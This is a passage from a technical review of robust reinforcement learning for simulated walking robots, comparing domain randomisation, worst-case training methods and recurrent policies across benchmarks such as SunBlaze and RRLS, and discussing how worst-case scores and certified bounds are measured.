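The analysis also assumes that the true system is linear and that the method finds its optimal controller. The failures of EPOpt-style training show that neural policies can be far from optimal. Finally, the ellipsoid shrinks as data arrive, whereas an engineer who sets the friction range by hand may never revise it.

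### The average depends on a choice too

Engineers who use domain randomisation still have to make these decisions. Byrd and colleagues complain that it tends to produce overly conservative policies when the environments vary widely, as others complain of worst-case training. The policy that walked on its knees in a deep crouch was trained to do well on average across its environments.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured how the width of the randomisation ranges affected how well a humanoid robot kept to a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. Medium ranges therefore worked best, although wide ones look safer and narrow ones are simpler, and the engineers had to find them by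 trial.

Calculating the average return requires a probability for every value in the range, as well as the range itself. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. Even a uniform distribution is a substantive choice. If the Walker's friction is uniform between 0.2 and 2.5, 13 per cent of episodes have friction below 0.5. If the logarithm of friction is uniform over the same range, 36 per cent do, so the policy trains on slippery floors nearly three times as often. The true worst case is the same under both distributions, but the average return changes. The worst-10% return also changes, because the distribution determines which environments make up the worst tenth.

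Some methods choose the distribution automatically. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hand-set bounds as brittle and tests DORAEMON, a method that searches for the most spread-out distribution on which the policy still succeeds at a required rate. Like FARR, DORAEMON replaces a list of ranges with a performance threshold, but it applies the threshold to the policy in training, while FARR applies it to the best policy for each environment. DORAEMON may therefore give little probability to a solvable environment because the current policy does badly there, whereas an engineer worried about the worst case would want to give that environment more.

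*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomising only around the remaining uncertainty, including plausible dependencies between parameters. The same procedure would improve an uncertainty set. How far measurement can replace judgement depends on the application. Tanabe and colleagues mention a controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. A factory can measure those differences, and the controller's average performance over them predicts how the product line will perform. For a single robot on a floor that nobody has measured, the probabilities are the engineer's judgement, just as the limits of an uncertainty set would be.

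## The benchmarks and how they measure the worst case

Researchers who use a shared benchmark inherit its designers' choice of which parameters vary, over what ranges and with what distribution. They also inherit its scoring method, which often isn't the worst-case return. Until about 2018, researchers usually judged a policy by its return in the environment where it had trained. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) found that this practice leads to the wrong choice of algorithm when quantities such as the robot's mass change between training and testing.

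### SunBlaze and the MRPO version of it

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one of the first benchmarks that change the physics at test time. Researchers often call it SunBlaze, after the GitHub account that hosts its code. Its six tasks are four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, plus Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each task comes in three versions. In the deterministic version, the parameters stay at their normal values. In the random and extreme versions, the simulator draws each parameter uniformly at the start of an episode and holds it fixed until the end.

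| | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: motor power | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah: motor power | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Both: torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Both: friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Packer and colleagues chose these ranges by hand so that a policy trained in the deterministic version would perform poorly in the random one and fail in the extreme one. In the extreme version, all three parameters are extreme at once, so a Hopper with ordinary power and density on a very slippery floor appears in neither the random nor the extreme version. Such mixed cases make up three quarters of the full range between the outermost values.

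The score is the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which the policy reaches a goal, which for the Hopper and the HalfCheetah is to walk 20 metres. Packer and colleagues prefer this to return because a heavier torso uses more energy, which changes the return even if the robot covers the same distance. They report three numbers:

- **Default:** the success rate after training and testing in the deterministic version.
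- **Interpolation:** the success rate after training and testing in the random version.
- **Extrapolation:** the geometric mean of three success rates, from deterministic training with random tests, deterministic training with extreme tests, and random training with extreme tests.

Two of the three rates in the extrapolation score come from policies trained in a single environment. Only the remaining rate would matter to an engineer who always randomises the simulator.

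On the Hopper, a memoryless PPO policy scored 86 per cent in the default setting, 40 on interpolation and 10 on extrapolation. Over all six tasks, PPO averaged 78, 71 and 48 per cent, and adding EPOpt raised these to 85, 85 and 59. But when Packer and colleagues added EPOpt to A2C, another standard algorithm, the combination scored below 8 per cent on all three measures. They also tested recurrent policies, including RL², which proved hard to train.

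The EPOpt-style training of Jiang and colleagues may have done so badly on the HalfCheetah because it lacked an initial phase of training on all episodes. Packer and colleagues trained on all episodes for the first 100 iterations before switching to the worst tenth, and their EPOpt with PPO did better than plain PPO on that robot. However, the two experiments used different friction ranges and scores.

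None of SunBlaze's scores measures the worst case. A policy that fell whenever friction was below 0.53 could still score 95 per cent on interpolation, because only 5 per cent of the random environments have friction that low.

Jiang and colleagues adapted SunBlaze to test MRPO, scoring average and worst-10% return instead of success. Their Hopper has the same density and friction ranges as SunBlaze's random version. Their HalfCheetah has friction of up to 2.25, far beyond SunBlaze's extreme version, so HalfCheetah results on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

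### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine and colleagues designed the 2024 suite RRLS to measure worst-case return. It has six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, a cart that balances a pole, and a humanlike robot that has to stand up from the floor. Each task has uncertainty sets with one, two and three parameters, except the cart, which has at most two. The largest set for each task is below, with normal values in brackets.

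| Task | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1 to 3 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01 to 3 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01 to 3 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1 to 4 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1 to 7 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1 to 3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1 to 3 (1.0) | Torso mass 0.1 to 3 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1 to 4 (3.93) |
| Walker | Friction 0.1 to 4 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1 to 5 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1 to 6 (3.93) |
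| Humanoid standing up | Torso mass 0.1 to 16 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1 to 5 (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1 to 8 (4.53) |
| Cart and pole | Pole mass 1 to 31 (4.90) | Cart mass 1 to 11 (9.42) | None |

These ranges are much wider than SunBlaze's. The Ant's front left leg can weigh between a quarter of and 75 times its normal mass. The Hopper's normal torso mass is above its range, so every Hopper in the test has a lighter torso than normal.

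In the main test, the parameters stay fixed for the whole episode. RRLS lays an evenly spaced grid over the uncertainty set and runs the policy for several episodes at each grid point. The lowest result is the worst-case score, and the mean over the grid is the average score. RRLS also has a second group of uncertainty sets, based on RARL, which limit the forces an adversary can apply.

Zouitine and colleagues published scores for five methods on the three-parameter sets of five tasks, leaving out the cart. All five methods build on TD3, and none has memory. Each trained for 5 million steps. Plain TD3 trained only at the normal parameter values. NR-MDP has an adversary that mixes its own actions into the policy's. The tables show means and standard deviations over ten seeds, with five episodes per seed in each environment.

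| Worst-case return | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 ± 824 | −546 ± 159 | 69 ± 43 | 64,577 ± 16,607 | 114 ± 211 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 ± 395 | 2,211 ± 916 | 245 ± 167 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 1,318 ± 778 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 ± 649 | 2,032 ± 410 | 274 ± 132 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 2,214 ± 1,330 |
| RARL | 960 ± 744 | −212 ± 219 | 170 ± 46 | 67,822 ± 21,555 | 360 ± 186 |
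| NR-MDP | −745 ± 485 | −819 ± 63 | 6 ± 9 | 48,318 ± 11,093 | 16 ± 4 |

| Average return | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 ± 1,469 | 2,351 ± 357 | 733 ± 382 | 100,533 ± 12,298 | 2,965 ± 685 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 ± 143 | 6,170 ± 443 | 1,688 ± 226 | 110,940 ± 22,396 | 4,611 ± 463 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 ± 317 | 4,001 ± 315 | 1,193 ± 255 | 109,598 ± 12,992 | 4,311 ± 878 |
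| RARL | 4,651 ± 395 | 207 ± 887 | 276 ± 52 | 104,765 ± 17,401 | 2,493 ± 1,114 |
| NR-MDP | 4,198 ± 91 | 1,389 ± 283 | 340 ± 4 | 92,972 ± 2,251 | 1,501 ± 454 |

M2TD3 has the highest worst-case return on four of the five tasks, and domain randomisation has the highest average return on all five. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation does well even in the HalfCheetah's worst case because that robot is naturally stable, so training for caution brings little benefit. On the Hopper, M2TD3's worst-case return is less than a quarter of its average. The published scores include no oracle, so it is unclear whether any policy could do much better in the Hopper's worst environment.

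### Seeds and normalised scores

M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is less certain than the ranking suggests. It leads by almost ten standard errors on the Ant but only about 1.8 on the Walker, and on the other three tasks the two methods are within one standard error of each other. The average scores are more conclusive, with domain randomisation ahead by more than four standard errors on the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Ten seeds are therefore enough to establish most of M2TD3's loss in average return, but they establish its worst-case gain only on the Ant.

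Many experiments use fewer seeds. SunBlaze's results come from five runs and MRPO's from four. With three seeds and the same spread, M2TD3's lead on the Walker would be only about one standard error. A mean over seeds can also hide individual failures. M2TD3's worst-case return on the Walker averages 2,214 with a standard deviation of 1,330, so a single trained policy could be much worse than the mean.

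To combine tasks with such different returns, Zouitine and colleagues rescale each score v to

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

which gives TD3 a score of 0 and, on these tasks, M2TD3 a score of 1. The means over the five tasks are as follows.

| | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

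These figures measure improvement over TD3, not return. Domain randomisation's score of 1.68 means that its improvement over TD3 was 68 per cent larger than M2TD3's. Its raw average return was 34 per cent higher than M2TD3's on the Ant and only 1 per cent higher on the humanoid.

The scale also exaggerates differences on tasks where M2TD3 barely improves on TD3. On the humanoid, domain randomisation's worst-case return is 90 per cent of M2TD3's, but its rescaled score is only 0.04 because plain TD3 also reaches 90 per cent. M2TD3's rescaled score there is 1 ± 3.32. Despite this noise, the humanoid counts as much in the mean as the Ant, where the difference is clear. IWOCS's extreme Hopper scores came from a similar scale, so the raw returns are worth checking whenever a rescaled mean is far from the median.

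### Robust-Gymnasium and the tests of 2026

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, with more than 60 tasks that include robot arms, humanoid robots and teams of robots. The user chooses what to disturb (observations, actions, rewards or dynamics) and how often (at every step, once per episode or at some other interval). For many tasks, the listed options cover only observations, actions and rewards, so the collection contains far fewer than 60 tests of hidden physics.

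In one task that changes the physics, the Ant's starting gravity varies from its normal value to about twice that, and wind strength varies from 0.8 to 1.2. Both then rise and fall along a sine wave during training. In another task, the Hopper's torso length varies from 0.3 to 0.5 and its foot length from 0.29 to 0.49. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse in both tasks than when the physics stayed constant.

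In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues usually score a policy by its return in the original environment, where it is to be deployed. They mention CVaR and worst-case return as alternatives but report neither in their main experiments. They used three seeds for single robots and five for teams. The benchmark is useful for comparing many kinds of disturbance, but its standard results don't show how a policy does in the worst environment of a set.

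Researchers were still using a mixture of tests in 2026. The RAPO and RACER experiments, for example, measured robustness in different ways. Similar tests now exist for language models that operate software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models under 22 kinds of disturbance, such as typing errors and timeouts, and adapted domain randomisation to train more robust models.

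### One bad environment in a hundred

The choice of score can decide which policy ranks higher. Suppose a test has 100 environments. Policy C returns 2,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, while policy D returns 1,700 in all of them.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1,980 | 1,700 |
| Worst-10% return | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1,700 |
| Environments with a return above 1,000 | 99% | 100% |

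Policy C has the highest average return and the highest worst-10% return, although it fails completely in one environment. Its worst-10% return is 1,800, the average of one return of 0 and nine of 2,000. A policy that returned 1,800 in each of its ten worst environments would have the same score. The worst-10% return can therefore support a claim that a policy generally does better in difficult environments, but not a claim that it avoids disastrous failure in all of them.

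The success rate shows little of the difference between C and D, and the minimum depends only on the worst result. If papers published the return in every environment, readers could apply whichever measure suits their robot.

### Grids and noise

A measured minimum can be too high because the test missed the worst environment. Testing ten evenly spaced values of each parameter requires 10 environments for one parameter, 100 for two, 1,000 for three and 10²⁰ for twenty. At five episodes of 1,000 steps per environment, the three-parameter grid takes 5 million steps, as many as the RRLS baselines used for training.

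Even ten values per parameter leave wide gaps. For HalfCheetah's friction range of 0.1 to 4, the two lowest values would be 0.1 and 0.53, so the grid would skip the normal friction of 0.4. If the policy failed only between 0.2 and 0.5, the test would miss the failure.

A grid works well when the worst environment is at a corner of the set, for example where friction is lowest and both masses are highest, because the grid includes the corners. Random draws rarely land near a corner. With three parameters, only one draw in 1,000 falls in the outermost tenth of all three ranges at a given corner. However, random draws don't repeat the same few values of each parameter, so they are less likely than a grid to miss a narrow band of friction.

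Noise, by contrast, makes the measured minimum too low. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 2,000 in each of 100 environments, and the returns of individual episodes have a standard deviation of 300. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of the 100 measured returns will typically be as follows.

| Episodes per environment | Typical measured minimum | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
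| 1 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,660 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1,860 | 2,000 |

Taking the minimum selects the environment with the worst luck. With 1,000 environments and five episodes in each, the typical minimum falls to about 1,570, so a finer grid makes the same policy look worse. The bias is also larger for policies whose returns vary more from episode to episode, which can distort comparisons between policies. Averaging over the worst tenth reduces this bias but does not remove it. With one episode per environment, the worst-10% return in this example would still be about 500 points too low.

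One remedy that takes little compute is to run many new episodes in the environment that had the lowest measured return. The mean return over these episodes is an unbiased estimate of the expected return in that environment. The true minimum over the set may still be lower, if the worst environment is a different one or lies between the grid points.

### What a finite sample can certify

A random sample of environments cannot establish a policy's true minimum return, but it can limit, with a stated confidence, the fraction of environments in which the policy does worse than the lowest return observed. Suppose an engineer draws N environments from a distribution P, measures the policy's exact expected return in each, and notes the lowest. If the policy does worse than this in more than a fraction ε of all environments, then all N draws must have missed the worst fraction ε, which has a probability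 of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 300, this bound is 1 per cent when ε is about 0.015, so the engineer can state with 99 per cent confidence that the policy does worse than the noted return in at most 1.5 per cent of environments. At the same confidence, 100 draws give a limit of 4.5 per cent, and reducing the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 4,600 draws.

This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, so 300 draws give the same guarantee for twenty unknown parameters as for one. A grid gives no such guarantee because its points are not random draws from P.

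In practice, the engineer has only an estimate of the return in each environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the argument to cover this. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of environments and divide it into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set, using any algorithm.
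3. In each verification environment, record many episodes and estimate a range for every transition probability.
4. Compute the policy's worst performance within those ranges. This is a lower bound on its true performance in that environment, with a small chance of error.
5. Take the lowest of these bounds as the guaranteed performance, and calculate how often a new environment could fall below it.

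The last calculation allows a few of the lower bounds to be wrong. Requiring all of them to be right would sharply reduce the overall confidence when there are many environments.

In one experiment by Schnitzer and colleagues, a drone had to reach a target in unknown weather without hitting an obstacle. They used 300 environments for verification, with up to a million recorded episodes in each. The method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.71, and certified with 99 per cent confidence that the policy would fall below this in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. The policy's true success probability in the worst verification environment, which the method could not observe, was 0.711, so having to estimate it barely lowered the guarantee. The policy fell below 0.71 in only 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments.

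An engineer can also discard the worst few verification environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but weakens the bound on how often the policy will fall below it. The bound rises from 2.7 per cent with none discarded to 5.2 per cent with five and 7.5 per cent with ten. In the drone experiment, the policy fell below the guarantee in 2.3 per cent of new environments with five discarded and 5.7 per cent with ten.

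The certificate doesn't limit how badly the policy does in the remaining environments. A drone that always crashed in 2 per cent of weather conditions could still satisfy the 2.7 per cent bound. The bound holds only if the engineer keeps the verification environments out of training and the real environments follow the distribution from which the sample came. If the sample came mostly from calm days and the drone flies mostly in storms, the bound no longer applies.

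## Direct comparisons: memory trained on the average against worst-case training

Ni and colleagues ran the most direct test of memory against worst-case training, using their recurrent policy on MRPO's own benchmark. The benchmark consisted of the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with hidden density and friction drawn from the ranges that Jiang and colleagues chose. The recurrent policy used TD3, had an LSTM in both the actor and the critic, and received only the robot's observations. It was trained to maximise average return for 3 million simulated steps, with four random seeds. The scores are the mean return over 100 test environments and the mean over the worst ten, averaged over the last fifth of training.

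On the HalfCheetah, the recurrent policy finished far ahead of MRPO on both measures, although only MRPO's training is meant to raise the worst-case return. Ni and colleagues describe their policy as at least comparable to MRPO on all three robots. In a later summary for a wider audience, they make the stronger claim that it "performs better in all the tasks". If so, an engineer could get a better worst-case return than MRPO's by adding memory to the policy, without training for the worst case.

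### The scores in MRPO's own paper

The scores that Jiang and colleagues published for MRPO do not support this conclusion.

| | Recurrent policy: average | Recurrent policy: worst 10% | MRPO: worst 10% | Memoryless domain randomisation: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,278 ± 454 | 1,587 ± 355 | 2,167 | 1,883 |
| Hopper | 2,392 ± 127 | 1,169 ± 304 | 2,048 | 1,254 |
| Walker | 1,807 ± 347 | 766 ± 504 | 1,878 | 1,705 |

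MRPO's worst-10% return is higher than the recurrent policy's by 580 points on the HalfCheetah, 879 on the Hopper and 1,112 on the Walker. Each gap is about three standard errors or more. Even a memoryless PPO policy trained with plain domain randomisation has a higher worst-10% return than the recurrent policy on every robot, though only the gap on the Walker is too large to attribute to chance.

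Ni and colleagues ran MRPO themselves and plotted its learning curves next to their own. MRPO must therefore have scored much lower in their HalfCheetah runs than in those of Jiang and colleagues, most likely because the length of training differed.

### Thirty iterations or several hundred

Each MRPO iteration runs 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so one iteration can take 100,000 steps. At that rate, 3 million steps are enough for only 30 iterations. Jiang and colleagues averaged their scores over 50 consecutive iterations after the learning curves had flattened. Those 50 iterations alone could take 5 million steps, more than the recurrent policy's whole training. The paper's main text does not give the total number of iterations. Falls end some episodes early and make iterations shorter, but mostly at the start of training, before the robot can stay upright.

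The two sets of scores therefore come from different stages of learning, and both can be correct. The recurrent policy may lead after 3 million steps and MRPO may overtake it later. MRPO's schedule may add to this effect. Jiang and colleagues raise κ gradually, so a run that stops early may end before the worst environments get their full weight.

On this reading, the HalfCheetah result is about sample efficiency, the return a method achieves for a given number of simulated steps. Ni and colleagues claim an advantage of over 80 per cent in sample efficiency on that robot. But their abstract also claims better asymptotic performance (performance once learning has levelled off) on 18 of their 21 tasks. A budget of 3 million steps can't support that claim for the robust tasks.

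Much of the advantage in sample efficiency probably comes from TD3's reuse of stored experience rather than from memory. With 600,000 updates, each on at least 32 stretches of 64 steps, the recurrent policy trained on each simulated step about 400 times or more. MRPO's algorithm, PPO, uses each step only a few times. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) notes that EPOpt needs even more data for each round of training because it discards 90 of every 100 episodes.

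One difference in measurement should have favoured the recurrent policy. Jiang and colleagues report returns from training episodes, in which PPO adds randomness to its actions to explore. This usually lowers the return, so MRPO would probably have scored higher in a test without the randomness.

### A shortfall on the policy's own objective

The average returns also suggest that the recurrent policy had not finished learning. It trained to maximise average return and reached 2,278 on the HalfCheetah and 1,807 on the Walker, while the memoryless policies that Jiang and colleagues trained with domain randomisation averaged 2,970 and 2,305. A recurrent network can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy must do at least as well as the memoryless ones. The recurrent policy therefore fell well short of the best average return it could have achieved on both robots, and its low worst-10%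 returns there may reflect incomplete training.

On the Hopper, by contrast, the recurrent policy's average return is 135 points above MRPO's, but its worst-10% return is 879 points lower. The training objective may explain this gap, because training on the average does little to reward improvement in the worst environments. Raising the recurrent policy's worst-10% return from 1,169 to 2,048 would add only 88 points to its average, less than the spread between its seeds. The environments themselves don't explain the gap, since MRPO averaged 2,048 in its own worst 10% without any memory. Longer training might still close it, but nobody has published such a run.

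### The cost in computing time

On HalfCheetah, the recurrent policy needed about 21 hours for 3 million simulated steps, 17.5 times as long as the 72 minutes MRPO needed. In 21 hours, MRPO could have run more than 50 million steps, or about 500 iterations of full-length episodes. The recurrent policy ran on a graphics card and MRPO on ordinary processors, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in computation.

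At equal computing time, the published evidence favours MRPO. Ni and colleagues argue that sample efficiency often matters more than computing time, which is true when each step wears out a physical robot. But both methods here need a simulator that can change density and friction at will, and they train entirely in it, so an engineer using them is limited by computing time rather than by the number of steps.

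### Choosing the best variant

Ni and colleagues reported the variant of their recipe with the best average return across the three robots. The options they list allow 24 variants for this benchmark. They used the same four seeds to choose the best variant and to report its scores, so those scores are probably too high.

The size of this effect depends on how much the variants really differ. If all 24 were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the winner's combined score would be about two standard errors too high. Spread over three robots, that is roughly 250 points of average return on the HalfCheetah. In practice some variants are clearly worse than others, which reduces the bias. Jiang and colleagues tuned MRPO too, so the bias may affect both methods. It can't explain why the recurrent policy scores below MRPO's published results, since correcting for it would lower the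 recurrent policy's scores further.

### An oracle that lost

On HalfCheetah, the recurrent policy also outperformed the oracle, which can only mean that the oracle was badly trained. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this. They trained the oracle with the recurrent policy's settings and expect it to outperform the recurrent policy after further tuning.

One of those settings may have especially handicapped the oracle. Each sample in a recurrent update is a sequence of 64 steps. If the oracle's updates used the same number of samples but each was a single step, the oracle learned from 1/64 as much data per update.

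This also weakens the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of memory. Ni and colleagues trained memoryless TD3 and SAC policies on average return, again with the recurrent policy's settings, and plotted whichever did better. The recurrent and memoryless policies therefore had the same objective and nearly the same algorithm. But if the settings hurt the performance of an oracle that was given the hidden information, they probably hurt a memoryless policy too, and any lead the recurrent policy has over it could come from the settings.

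### Memory or the learning algorithm

Unlike MRPO, the recurrent policy has memory, and it also uses a different objective and learning algorithm. The algorithm alone seems to have a large effect. Ni and colleagues also ran a recurrent policy with PPO on HalfCheetah, and their TD3 version learned faster and more steadily. Both versions have memory and train on average return, so the difference must come from the algorithm and its implementation. MRPO is also built on PPO, so it probably has some of the same disadvantage.

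TD3 isn't always a good choice for recurrent policies either. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Baselines for Memory-Based Continuous Control*, Yang and Nguyen (2021) found that recurrent TD3 failed on some tasks, while recurrent SAC came close to the best possible performance on nearly all the tasks. The performance of a single recurrent policy, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about memory in general.

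### What MRPO's policy observes

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues write that MRPO and EPOpt are closer to oracle policies because they have access to the true state of the environment. If this were right, the recurrent policy would have beaten MRPO on HalfCheetah with less information, which would be a remarkable result.

MRPO's policy takes only the robot's state as input, not the density or friction. MRPO uses those values only during training, to select episodes, while EPOpt selects episodes without them. Both methods need a simulator with adjustable parameters, and so does training the recurrent policy with domain randomisation.

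At test time, the recurrent policy therefore has more information than MRPO's policy. It receives the same observations and also remembers the earlier ones.

### EPOpt inside and outside the training range

Ni and colleagues made a second comparison on SunBlaze, where motor power is hidden along with density and friction. They took the EPOpt scores from Packer and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot walked 20 metres.

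| | Hopper: interpolation | Hopper: extrapolation | HalfCheetah: interpolation | HalfCheetah: extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent TD3 | 75.7 ± 13.8 | 29.9 ± 2.9 | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 65.6 ± 1.1 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 80.8 ± 29.2 | 21.4 ± 16.6 | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 53.4 ± 9.4 |
| Memoryless PPO | 39.7 ± 16.7 | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 95.0 ± 3.0 | 38.5 ± 15.1 |
| Recurrent A2C | 10.4 ± 15.1 | 1.3 ± 1.2 | 74.7 ± 13.5 | 43.0 ± 7.8 |

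Inside the training range, the recurrent policy and EPOpt perform about equally. Outside it, the recurrent policy leads by 12 points on HalfCheetah, which is nearly three standard errors. Its lead of 8.5 points on Hopper is only about one standard error, because EPOpt's five runs varied widely.

Here the training budgets probably favoured EPOpt. Packer and colleagues trained EPOpt for 15,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or up to 15 million steps in total, compared with 3 million for the recurrent policy. However, only the last third of EPOpt's training used the worst-case objective. In that phase it ran 50 iterations and kept ten episodes from each, so it used only 500 of the 15,000 episodes to improve the worst tenth. With so little worst-case training, the resulting policy is not a strong representative of that approach.

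EPOpt's lead over plain PPO is also hard to interpret. EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes before each update, while plain PPO updated after 128 to 512 steps. Larger batches make updates less noisy, so part of EPOpt's advantage may come from batch size rather than from concentrating on bad environments.

Ni and colleagues conclude that a recurrent network's learned inference carries over to new conditions. The extrapolation score is poor evidence for this, because two of its three success rates come from training in a single environment, where there is nothing to infer. Those two rates measure how well an LSTM policy trained with TD3 tolerates unfamiliar physics.

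Only the third success rate, from training in the random version and testing in the extreme one, measures whether learned inference still works outside its training range. The combined score, which is the geometric mean of the three rates, can hide differences in the third. For example, rates of 60, 15 and 30 per cent give a combined score of 30 per cent, and so do rates of 60, 10 and 45 per cent.

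### The four combinations in 2018

Packer and colleagues had already trained all four combinations of memory and objective. They ran PPO and A2C with and without an LSTM, and trained each version both ordinarily and with EPOpt. The table shows the average interpolation success over six tasks, in per cent.

| | PPO, memoryless | PPO, LSTM | A2C, memoryless | A2C, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 71 | 41 | 77 | 72 |
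| EPOpt | 85 | 15 | 8 | 21 |

In these figures, PPO performed much worse with memory, and worse still with both memory and worst-case training. However, the recurrent PPO policies mostly failed even when trained and tested in one fixed environment, where nothing was hidden. They succeeded in 27 per cent of episodes there, against 78 per cent for memoryless PPO, and recurrent PPO with EPOpt succeeded in 6 per cent. On the Hopper, no recurrent PPO policy succeeded in any test episode, with or without EPOpt. These results show how hard the networks were to train, but they are weak evidence about the value of memory once training works.

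The A2C policies trained on average return are more informative, because the versions with and without an LSTM both learned most of the tasks. The LSTM version scored slightly lower on interpolation, and the two were close on extrapolation, at 61 per cent with the LSTM and 64 without. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM version did slightly better outside the training range.

RL² did worse than these simpler recurrent policies. It averaged 46 per cent success on interpolation with A2C and 30 per cent with PPO, although the A2C version nearly always succeeded on the pendulum. Packer and colleagues also tested RL² with one episode per environment, which makes it the same as recurrent A2C except that the network receives past actions, rewards and end-of-episode signals. Interpolation success was about 65 per cent with these extra inputs and 72 per cent without them. Ni and colleagues later found, similarly,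 that their best variant for hidden density and friction used observations alone.

In 2018, Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained in varied environments generalised better overall than either specialised approach. In 2022, Ni and colleagues achieved far better results with a recurrent policy on the same Hopper task. The 2018 failures therefore came largely from the implementation. Packer and colleagues used only on-policy algorithms, and Ni and colleagues report that the actor and critic in Packer's simpler recurrent policies shared one memory.

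### What later work has and has not tested

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between recurrent TD3 and MRPO with enough training for both, or to have tested a recurrent policy trained on average return against M2TD3, IWOCS or RAPO. Researchers who develop robust methods usually compare them with other memoryless methods. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, has four baselines, all using PPO: MRPO, EPOpt, and domain randomisation with uniform and with Gaussian distributions. The published RRLS baselines have no memory either.

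Giving the recurrent part of the network a lower learning rate than the rest makes off-policy training more stable, so a recurrent policy trained today might do better than the one from 2022. Fujinami and colleagues extended a convergence analysis of policy gradient methods from memoryless controllers to controllers that use a fixed number of past values. They analyse average cost in linear-quadratic control and do not compare it with the worst case, but they suggest that worst-case methods may scale less well to complex nonlinear systems.

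Some experiments change only the memory or only the objective, but they use different tasks. Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the puck task, training all of them on average return. Jiang and colleagues compared average and worst-case objectives without memory, and Lanier and colleagues compared several objectives, all with LSTM policies. Combining these results can't show whether the benefits of memory and worst-case training add up or overlap.

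### A fair test

A fair test would train all four combinations on the same tasks with the same learning algorithm. The hypothetical worst-10% returns below illustrate why comparing only two of them is not enough.

| | Memoryless | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on average return | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Trained for the worst case | 1,900 | 2,000 |

In the full table, memory adds 600 points under average training but only 100 under worst-case training. Switching from average to worst-case training adds 200 points for a recurrent policy and 700 for a memoryless one. The choice seems to hardly matter if we compare only the recurrent policy trained on the average, which scores 1,800, with the memoryless policy trained for the worst case, which scores 1,900.

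M2TD3 is a convenient starting point because it is already TD3 with a search for the worst parameter added. Replacing the search with random draws gives average training. The critic should receive the true parameter in all four versions or in none, because this information alone could speed up learning. The adversary should keep the environment fixed for the whole episode, or the recurrent policy will learn to ignore its earlier experience.

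All four versions could use the same recurrent network to keep the comparison equal, with the memoryless versions wiping its memory after every step. The comparison should also include an ordinary memoryless network, in case the wiped one is unusually hard to train. Each version and the oracle would need separate tuning with the same number of trials, and the final scores should come from new seeds.

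Training should continue until every curve is flat. Plotting each curve against both simulated steps and computing time would then show whether one method only learns faster or also ends up better, and would let readers compare the methods under whichever budget they have.

The ranking of methods also depends on the choice of parameter ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues found that domain randomisation was the most robust method under one choice of ranges on the HalfCheetah, but did worse than adversarial training under another. The test should therefore use at least two training distributions for each robot.

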